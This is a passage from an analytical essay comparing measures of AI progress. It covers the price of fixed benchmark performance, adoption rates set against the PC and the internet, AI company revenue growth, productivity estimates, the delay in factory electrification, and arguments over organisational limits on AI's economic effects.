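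An exam score is also easier to optimise than a lumen-hour. Developers can train a small model specifically for a benchmark, so that it cheaply matches an older model's score but not its performance on other tasks. Emberson and Roodman mention this risk. It would make the price of real ability fall more slowly than the price of the score, and the five benchmarks alone can't measure the difference.

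### Testing the lead over DNA sequencing

Farmer and Lafond's random walk adds a margin of error. By their rule that faster technologies are more volatile, a log rate of 2.56 goes with a volatility of

0.02 + 0.76 × 2.56 = 1.97

With three yearly changes, the standard error of AI's rate is 1.97/√3, or 1.14. Their own rate for DNA sequencing is 0.84, with a standard error of 0.24. AI's lead of 1.72 is therefore about 1.5 times the combined standard error of 1.16. If the two underlying rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven. Using Epoch's lower rate for sequencing raises the lead to only about 1.7 standard errors, assuming the same yearly volatility.

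This extrapolates the rule far beyond the data used to fit it. The fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data improved at a third of AI's rate, and nobody knows whether volatility keeps rising in proportion to the rate of improvement beyond that. The WeirdML time horizons were steadier than the rule predicts.

It would be better to estimate volatility from AI prices themselves, which Epoch's figures roughly allow. Suppose the log rate of price decline for an average performance level slows evenly from 4.3 to 1.5 over its first two years. The price then falls by 3.6 log units in the first year and 2.2 in the second. The standard deviation of the two changes is about 1.0, half what the rule gives. With that volatility, the standard error of AI's rate drops to 0.57 and its lead over sequencing grows to 2.8 standard errors.

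That exceeds the usual threshold of two, but not the threshold of 4.3 that applies when an analyst estimates volatility from only three yearly changes. The estimate of 1.0 is also crude, because it treats a regular slowdown as random, which exaggerates the noise, and starts from averages over many scores, which hide some of it. The test is therefore inconclusive. If AI kept its rate of 2.56, six yearly changes would put the lead above two standard errors even with the higher volatility.

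As in the comparison of sequencing with transistors, the uncertainty is about the long-run rate. The AI price did fall about 2,200-fold over three years at the pace Epoch measured, while sequencing's average rate would have cut the price only sixfold in that time.

### Software, hardware and competition

In *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT made a separate estimate, which came out lower. They collected token prices from archived copies of the website Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025. Multiplying those prices by the number of tokens each model used gave the cost of running a whole benchmark. They then fitted

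ln(benchmark cost) = a + b × ln(score/(1 − score)) + c × t

where the score is a fraction between 0 and 1 and t is the date in years. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in cost for a constant score. Their main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

For those models, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5, and 11.7-fold on the mock AIME contest, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold, but it was based on only 13 data points, and the interval was wide enough to include a price rise. Epoch's 13-fold figure is higher than all three estimates, but it is within the intervals for AIME and SWE-bench Verified and just above the one for GPQA Diamond.

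Gundlach and colleagues also divided the fall into causes. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, so competition keeps the price of such "open" models close to the cost of running them. A faster fall for all models than for open ones may therefore reflect shrinking profit margins. Dividing the fall for open models by the yearly improvement in hardware leaves a remainder for algorithms in a broad sense, which includes better training data and more efficient designs. The yearly factors multiply:

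| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The estimate for algorithms is about threefold a year on both benchmarks, which gives some support to the method. The competition row is much less certain because it includes anything that made prices fall faster for closed models than for open ones, such as technical advances that only the closed developers had.

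The difference between price and cost matters when comparing AI with sequencing, because the US genome institute publishes its centres' costs, not market prices. For open models, the price of a fixed level of performance fell 4.6-fold on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME, a log rate of about 1.5. If those prices are close to costs, AI's log rate of decline is about two and a half times that of sequencing, instead of four times.

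Nils H. Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, raised the related objection that part of the fall in price could be a subsidy, because investors cover AI companies' losses. A constant subsidy would lower the price only once, so the subsidy would have to keep growing for the price to keep falling. If companies had sold at cost in 2023 and at a fifth of cost three years later, the growing subsidy would explain a log rate of 0.54 (ln 5 divided by 3), about a fifth of the measured 2.56. Subsidies could make the trend look steeper, but they would have to be enormous to explain most of it.

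The price per question also may not cover the cost of developing the model. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an Epoch estimate that the cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. An existing level of performance can therefore become cheap to supply even as the cost of reaching a new level rises.

Like Epoch, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell fastest for the best performance. The price fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest, a difference that a single average mostly hides.

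Their intervals also allow a version of the rate test that uses errors estimated from AI prices. The standard errors of the log rates are 0.47 for GPQA Diamond and 0.49 for AIME. AI's rate then exceeds Farmer and Lafond's rate for sequencing by 1.6 standard errors on GPQA Diamond and 3.0 on AIME. Both figures are probably too large, because the regression treats prices of related models as independent observations.

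### The cheapest model or the whole market

Epoch's price applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the market as a whole, with 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. Zhu first estimated a capability score for each model from 64 benchmarks and then fitted

ln(price per token) = α + β × capability + δ

where δ takes a separate value for each month. The change in δ is the change in price at constant capability. Economists call this a hedonic index, and they have long used the method for computers.

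From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. The models also became more capable, and at the price the market put on capability, that improvement was worth 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted price therefore fell at a log rate of 0.51 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40% a year. That is about the rate for transistors in Farmer and Lafond's data and slower than the rate for DNA sequencing, so by this measure AI would not be the technology with the fastest-falling price.

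A customer who kept using the same model saved much less, because the posted prices of existing models fell by about 7% a year. Nearly all of the quality-adjusted decline came in months when new models entered the data, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February 2025 and GPT-5 mini and nano that September. Those two months account for half of the total decline. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall.

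Zhu's rate is sensitive to the spacing of the capability scale, a weakness that also affects other capability indices. Six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs consistent with test questions leaking into training data. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998) but lowered the rate from 0.51 to 0.34, or from 0.89 to 0.38 in a version that ignores measurement error. Epoch's method avoids this problem because it uses only whether a model reached a given score, although leaked questions can still inflate a model's score.

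Zhu's index also counts every listing equally, whether or not anyone uses it. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, a simpler version of the index fell at 1.94 a year with equal weights and at 3.07 when weighted by use. The second figure is above Epoch's 2.56, which suggests that buyers moved towards the models that offered the most for the money. But the data come from one marketplace, and the interval around 3.07 runs from 1.70 to 4.06.

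The weights don't fully explain the gap between the two studies. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token fell at 0.46 a year for the median level of January 2025 and at 0.84 for the 75th percentile, both far below Epoch's rate. Some of the difference may come from the units, since Epoch measures the price per answer and Zhu measures the price per token. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026. The results didn't show whether that price fell or rose, and Zhu's data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's price frontier.

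Two more estimates are at the upper end. Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that the price per token fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a CatalystNeuro blog post from August 2026, Benjamin Dichter estimates from costs per task that a given level of performance had become about 30 times cheaper within a year.

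| Study | Price measured | Yearly fall | Annual log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | cheapest token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold | 2.2 to 6.8 |
| CatalystNeuro | task at a fixed level | about 30-fold | 3.4 |
| Emberson and Roodman | cheapest answer at a fixed score | 13-fold | 2.56 |
| *The Price of Progress* | benchmark run at a fixed score | 5- to 12-fold | 1.5 to 2.5 |
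| Zhu, quality-adjusted | token, all models on sale | 1.7-fold | 0.51 |
| Zhu, same model | token, existing models only | 1.07-fold | 0.07 |

These numbers measure different things, and the right one depends on the claim. A figure near Epoch's suits a claim about how quickly a given exam score becomes cheap to buy. A statistical agency adjusting national accounts for AI prices needs something closer to Zhu's index, weighted by usage.

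Every price in the table leaves out part of what a company pays for finished work. Mira, a commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary, noted that useful work also includes retries, checks and a person who approves the result. Suppose a job costs $5 in AI and $5 in human checking. If the AI price falls 13-fold a year and the checking price stays the same, the total falls from $10 to $5.38 in the first year and to $5.03 in the second. Further falls in the AI price can save at most another 3 cents.

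### Progress at a fixed price

The same data can also be used to measure how much performance improves at a fixed price. The best models have become more expensive to run, even though each old level of performance has become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a record score on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Part of the progress in headline scores may therefore come from spending more on each answer.

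To estimate how much, they fitted the trend in scores twice, once using only the date and once using both the date and the cost of the run. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer rose 3.7-fold a year without the cost and 2.0-fold with it, so including the cost cut the yearly rise in the log-odds roughly in half. The effect was smaller on AIME, where the yearly rise fell from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench Verified, where it fell from 1.1 to 0.9.

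The result for GPQA Diamond depends on which models the regression includes. It holds for the 53 observations that offered the best combination of score and price at the time. For the seven models that set outright records, adding cost to the regression did not change the trend. With so few models, and with costs rising over time, a regression can hardly separate the effect of the date from the effect of spending.

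METR's formula for the time horizon has no term for cost either, so higher spending could account for some of the growth in task length. The three benchmarks are not enough to determine how much. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so the small effects on mathematics and programming suggest that most of the growth might remain at a fixed budget. However, the programming estimate comes from only 13 observations. A direct check would cap spending on each task, such as at a fixed fraction of what a skilled person would charge, and measure the time horizons of old and new models under that cap.

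## Adoption, revenue and economic effect as outcome measures

The price of DNA sequencing has fallen about twelve times as fast as the price of household electricity once did, but few economists would say that sequencing has changed the economy more. A technology's effect depends on how many people use it, what they use it for and what they have to rebuild first, none of which a price chart shows.

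### Factory electrification

The economic historian Paul David described the best-known delay between a technology's introduction and its economic effect in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in Manhattan in 1882. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached about half only around 1920. Productivity growth in manufacturing did not jump until the 1920s.

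David's explanation starts with the layout of a steam-powered factory. One large engine turned shafts that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners packed the machines close to the engine, often on several floors, in buildings strong enough to hold the shafts. The shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use, and a fault in one could stop a whole floor.

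The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with electric motors and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then be light, single-storey buildings, with machines arranged in the order of the work, and workers could stop or move one machine without stopping the rest.

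Those gains required a new building, and the owner of a sound steam-powered factory had little reason to scrap it. Fast-growing industries, which were building new factories anyway, electrified first. Architects and engineers also had to learn the new designs, and power companies had to supply cheap, reliable electricity. David found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the productivity acceleration of the 1920s.

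David wrote the paper because computers posed the same puzzle. They are the better example of a fast trend with a late effect. Computing power had grown rapidly since 1940, yet American productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s. Growth picked up only around 1995, 14 years after the IBM PC, and stayed high for about a decade.

These histories explain how a large effect can come late, but people can also use them to excuse any technology that disappoints. In 1900, an observer could not have told from productivity statistics alone whether electric motors would transform factories or never bring large gains. David's two cases are also well known because the gains eventually came. To estimate how often such gains come, we need a list of technologies that someone drew up before knowing the outcome.

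### Adoption at equal ages

The share of people who use a technology, like a benchmark score, has to level off by 100%. If the share p follows a logistic curve up to that ceiling, the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise in a straight line over time. The slope of that line is a fairer measure of adoption speed than the percentage growth of the share, which falls as the share nears its ceiling.

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared AI with the personal computer (PC) and the internet. They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and modelled their questions on those the US government had asked about computers since 1984. They counted each technology's age from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. The latest figures for AI come from their *Generative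 Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The last column of the table is calculated from the shares.

| Technology | Earlier share | Later share | Yearly rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 45% in year 2 | 62% in year 3.5 | 0.40 |
| Internet | 20% in year 2 | 60% in year 7 | 0.36 |
| Personal computer | 20% in year 3 | 70% in year 22 | 0.12 |

AI passed 60% adoption in about half the time the internet took. But since August 2024, AI use has spread at about the same rate as the internet did in its fastest years, so AI's lead comes mainly from its first two years. The comparison is rough because each rate is based on two data points and the internet figures cover people of all ages.

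The internet also shows the risk of extending such a line. Internet use took about two more decades to rise from 60% to 90%, a slope of only 0.09. AI use would reach 90% in the autumn of 2030 at its recent slope, but would take about 19 years at the internet's later slope.

Small changes in method also affect the results. The 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put AI use in late 2024 at just under 40% and found that AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC. The version published in 2026 gives 45% and concludes that AI spread faster than the PC at work too. The choice of starting date has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that counting from GPT-3 would add two years to AI's age. AI would then have reached 62% in year five and a half, not far ahead of the internet.

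The main objection to the comparison is that the networks and devices AI needed were already in place when it arrived. An early PC user had to buy expensive hardware, and an early internet user needed a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT had a free version, and Bick and colleagues note that 96.8% of working-age Americans already lived in a home with internet access in 2022. Their original figures fit the objection. Outside work, where users would have had to pay for a computer themselves, 34% used AI after two years and 5% used a PC after three. At work, 27% used AI and 25% used a PC after the same intervals.

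A fairer comparison would use technologies that could also spread over existing infrastructure. Epoch AI partly allows for this by extending the long-run trend towards faster adoption. The time a technology took to reach 70% of US households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. If that trend continued, a technology introduced in 2022 would take about ten and a half years to reach 30% of households. ChatGPT took about two and a half years to reach weekly use by 30% of Americans. The trend includes only technologies that reached 70%, and it counts households instead of people, but neither seems likely to explain a fourfold gap.

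ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months. The closest matches for that speed are other free apps. Epoch AI names only two plausible cases of faster growth, the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads. Neither raised productivity much, so record adoption speed is weak evidence of a large economic effect.

### How deeply people use it

The same survey now measures what workers use AI for. It shows each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asks which they do and which they do with AI. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the share of workers using AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. It describes adoption as widespread but shallow. More than 40% of tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but fewer than 3% had rates above 50%.

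Workers' use of AI will probably deepen. In the working paper *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report that experienced users rely on AI for more of their tasks than newer users do, even among people who do similar work. They suggest that workers make a one-time effort to learn the technology on an obvious use and then apply it elsewhere. But the keenest users may also have started first, which could produce the same pattern.

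Estimates of AI's spread depend on what is counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers said they used it for work. Employees can use a free chatbot even if their employer hasn't adopted AI, much as early factory owners could install an electric motor and keep the old drive shafts. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, reports that only a quarter of users say they use AI every day, and that one of three recent surveys found a fall in use at work.

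### Revenue at equal size

Unlike the share of people using a product, revenue has no ceiling at 100%, and customers have to value a product to pay for it. Revenue is also measured on a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that it doubled. A fair comparison of revenue growth uses companies of the same size, because small companies can multiply their sales much more easily than large ones.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. It adds that technology companies with revenue above $1 billion very rarely grow by more than 100% a year. The table compares the two AI companies' figures with those from three other companies' annual accounts. The AI figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

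| Company | Revenue at start | Revenue at end | Annual log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2003–2006 | $1.5 billion | $10.6 billion | 0.66 |
| Anthropic, during 2025 | $1 billion | $9 billion | 2.20 |
| Moderna, 2020–2021 | $0.8 billion | $18.5 billion | 3.14 |
| Google, 2006–2011 | $10.6 billion | $37.9 billion | 0.25 |
| OpenAI, August 2025–August 2026 | $13 billion | over $40 billion | 1.12 |
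| Nvidia, fiscal 2023–2025 | $27 billion | $130.5 billion | 0.79 |

Both AI companies had log growth rates more than three times Google's at the same size. Nvidia came closer to OpenAI's pace, and from a larger base, but it was selling chips to the AI industry, so it is hardly an independent case.

Moderna grew faster than either AI company by selling a Covid-19 vaccine, but its revenue then fell to $6.8 billion in 2023 as demand dropped. This shows that record revenue growth does not guarantee that the revenue will last, though it is a single case from another industry, and AI companies do not depend on one emergency.

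Extrapolating revenue has worked over a short period. After each company reached $1 billion in revenue, Anthropic's grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. Epoch AI extended these trends and projected that Anthropic might overtake OpenAI in mid-2026. TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that this happened in the second quarter.

Revenue still measures economic effect poorly. It leaves out costs, and OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue in that quarter. It also leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Adding up the revenue of many AI companies can count the same money twice, because those that build applications pay those that supply the models. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* says that revenue sharing with cloud companies also inflates some of the totals.

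Falling prices make it hard to infer use from revenue. OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year. If its prices had fallen 13-fold over that year, as Epoch AI found for the price of reaching a fixed exam score, customers would have bought about 40 times as much. If prices had fallen 1.7-fold, which is Zhu's estimate for the whole market, they would have bought about five times as much.

### Productivity so far

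Most estimates of AI's effect on productivity start from the time workers say it saves them. Bick and colleagues asked users how many extra hours they would have needed the previous week without AI. The average answer was equivalent to 5.4% of their working time. Since 26.5% of workers used AI, the saving across all workers was

0.265 × 5.4% = 1.4%

From this, they estimated a potential productivity gain of 1.1%. The economist Daron Acemoglu had earlier estimated 0.7% using a different method, based on which tasks AI could affect.

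The gain is only potential, because saved time adds to output only if workers use it to produce more. People may also misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI. If the whole gain had arrived evenly over the two years since ChatGPT's release, it would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. In the 1920s, productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points.

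Data on actual output are harder to interpret. In a paper for a Brookings Institution conference, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found a statistically significant link between AI adoption and productivity across industries, of similar size in Europe and the United States. They do not claim that AI raised productivity, since more productive industries may adopt new tools sooner. They found no clear link between adoption and employment.

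These early results are consistent with either a large or a small eventual effect. Generative AI is four years old, counting from ChatGPT. The PC was the same age in 1985, a decade before the rise in productivity growth. AI's effect could come sooner, because a company can start using a new model the day it comes out. But companies that need to reorganise their work around AI may take years to do so.

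### Predicted breakthroughs and later markets

In each of 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, *MIT Technology Review* named ten technologies that it expected to have a "profound impact on the economy". For *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017), Jeffrey Funk looked up the size of their markets, mostly for 2015.

Funk could not find a market for seven of the 40 terms, such as "untangling code", because they were too broad or vague. Of the other 33, only four had sales above $10 billion: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Twenty-one had sales below $1 billion, including 14 below $100 million. Funk also found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that the magazine had missed, including smartphones, cloud computing and tablets. The magazine's only smartphone-related pick from those years was mobile phone viruses.

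A technology's cost can fall steeply without producing a large consumer market, as happened with personal genomics, a 2004 pick. The cost of sequencing a genome fell about 12,000-fold from 2001 to 2011, yet the personal genomics market was still below $1 billion in 2015. That figure excludes sequencing for research and medicine, but someone extrapolating from the cost trend alone would have expected a much larger consumer business.

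Funk blames the poor forecasts on the belief that new technologies come from scientific advances, which led the editors to university laboratories. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the editors because Funk chose the missed technologies knowing that they had succeeded. Many of the editors' picks were also components or laboratory methods, whose sales are naturally smaller than those of finished products such as phones.

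The result also depends on when the picks are checked. Natural language processing, which experts picked in 2001, had a market of between $1 billion and $5 billion in 2015. The field later produced today's language models, and by August 2026 OpenAI alone had a revenue run rate above $40 billion. Funk checked the picks after 10 to 14 years, but factory electrification took about 40. His check is good evidence that experts struggle to predict which technologies will have large effects, and weaker evidence that the ones they picked will stay small.

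### Chollet's case for linear progress

The AI researcher François Chollet makes a more general argument against inferring large effects from exponential trends. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he observes that the number of scientists and the computing power available to them have grown exponentially, yet the "general impression" is that science has advanced linearly. Physics in 1990 was not 50 times better than in 1940, and it may have progressed slightly less in those 50 years than in the 50 years before.

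Chollet attributes this to the growing difficulty of discovery and illustrates it with a simulation. A field has 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each chooses the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact for at most 100 points of effort. On average, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet interprets this as an exponential decline, which would cancel an exponential increase in the number of researchers and leave linear progress.

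The printed numbers do not support that reading. In an exponential decline each value is the same fraction of the one before, but here the second researcher achieves 39% of the first one's impact and the third achieves 79% of the second one's. The simulation also has a simple approximate solution. If researchers take the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort first, the total impact after n researchers is about

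816 × √n

until they have collected about two thirds of all the impact in the field. This predicts 816, 338 and 259 points for the first three researchers, close to Chollet's results. If the cumulative number of researchers grows exponentially, its square root also grows exponentially, at half the rate. The simulation therefore produces slower exponential progress and then a plateau as the discoveries run out. Chollet's further claim that a self-improving AI would stall without exponentially growing resources relies on the same exponential decline.

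Measuring impact is an even bigger problem. Chollet's claim that physics did not become 50 times better requires a unit of progress in physics, but he offers only an impression. A note at the top of the essay cites a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as supporting data. They asked scientists to compare Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in pairs, which ranks individual discoveries but does not add up the impact of a whole field. Counting prizes could not show exponential growth either, since each field gets at most one a year.

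When an outcome has a unit of measurement, its measured growth can be exponential. Transistor density grew this way for decades, although the research effort behind it had to keep rising. Chollet could correctly reply that density is not the same as impact. His argument is a good reason to measure effects separately from inputs, but it does not establish that the effects are linear.

### Organisations and the pace of change

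The organisational delay that David described is now central to a dispute about AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider the technology transformative. But they argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the pace of progress in capabilities. They attribute to many AI company leaders the opposing view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles.

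Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If a drug needs four years of discovery and six of trials, even instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.7 times as fast. Kapoor and colleagues treat this limit as the start of the analysis and ask whether computer simulations or different rules could shorten the trials.

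Evidence for their view comes from work where AI could do more than it does. The rate of AI use among medical secretaries is 16.8%, while a common measure of what AI can help with predicts 61%. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors are likely obstacles, according to the survey. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. Failures like this give hospitals a good reason to adopt AI slowly.

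The opposing case is that AI able to do research and management would loosen the limit. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay written in a personal capacity, imagines a company in which AI does the research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital. In this scenario, if people only slow the company down, competition will push its managers to step aside. The essay presents this as a danger rather than a goal. The scenario resembles one part of David's account, because a new company could organise itself around AI from the start, as fast-growing industries built electric factories while older ones kept their shafts.

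This argument is strongest for work done inside one company, such as writing software. It is weaker where the delay comes from outside, since a company without human managers would still need regulators to approve its drugs and patients to join its trials. It also depends on abilities that AI has not yet shown reliably. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests of open-ended research.

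The two sides are closer than they seem. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Capability charts can't settle the remaining dispute, because both sides expect capabilities to rise. The time from a promising drug to its approval, or from a model's release to its routine use in hospitals, would be more useful evidence. If those times shrink as AI improves, the organisational limit is weakening.

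### Matching claims to measures

The table covers the five kinds of claim that people draw from an exponential chart. Four of them are claims about effects, listed separately because use, dependence, willingness to pay and output each need a different measure.

| Claim | Measure that can test it | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| The trend is exponential | Unit cost, price of fixed performance or task length, but not a share or percentage score | Other curves through the same points |
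| The rate is high | Price of fixed performance | Other technologies at the same age, over equally long periods |
| The trend will last | The same series, with the research and computing behind it | Earlier trends, including those that stopped |
| The trend is speeding up | A measure on which equal steps represent equal amounts | The earlier part of the series, and changes of pace in other series |
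| Many people use it | Share of people using it, and how often | The PC and the internet at equal ages |
| Work depends on it | Share of tasks or working hours that involve it | Earlier workplace technologies at equal ages |
| Customers will pay for it | Revenue, alongside costs and prices | Other companies at equal size |
| It raises output | Output per hour worked | Similar industries that adopted it later, and the delays for electricity and computers |
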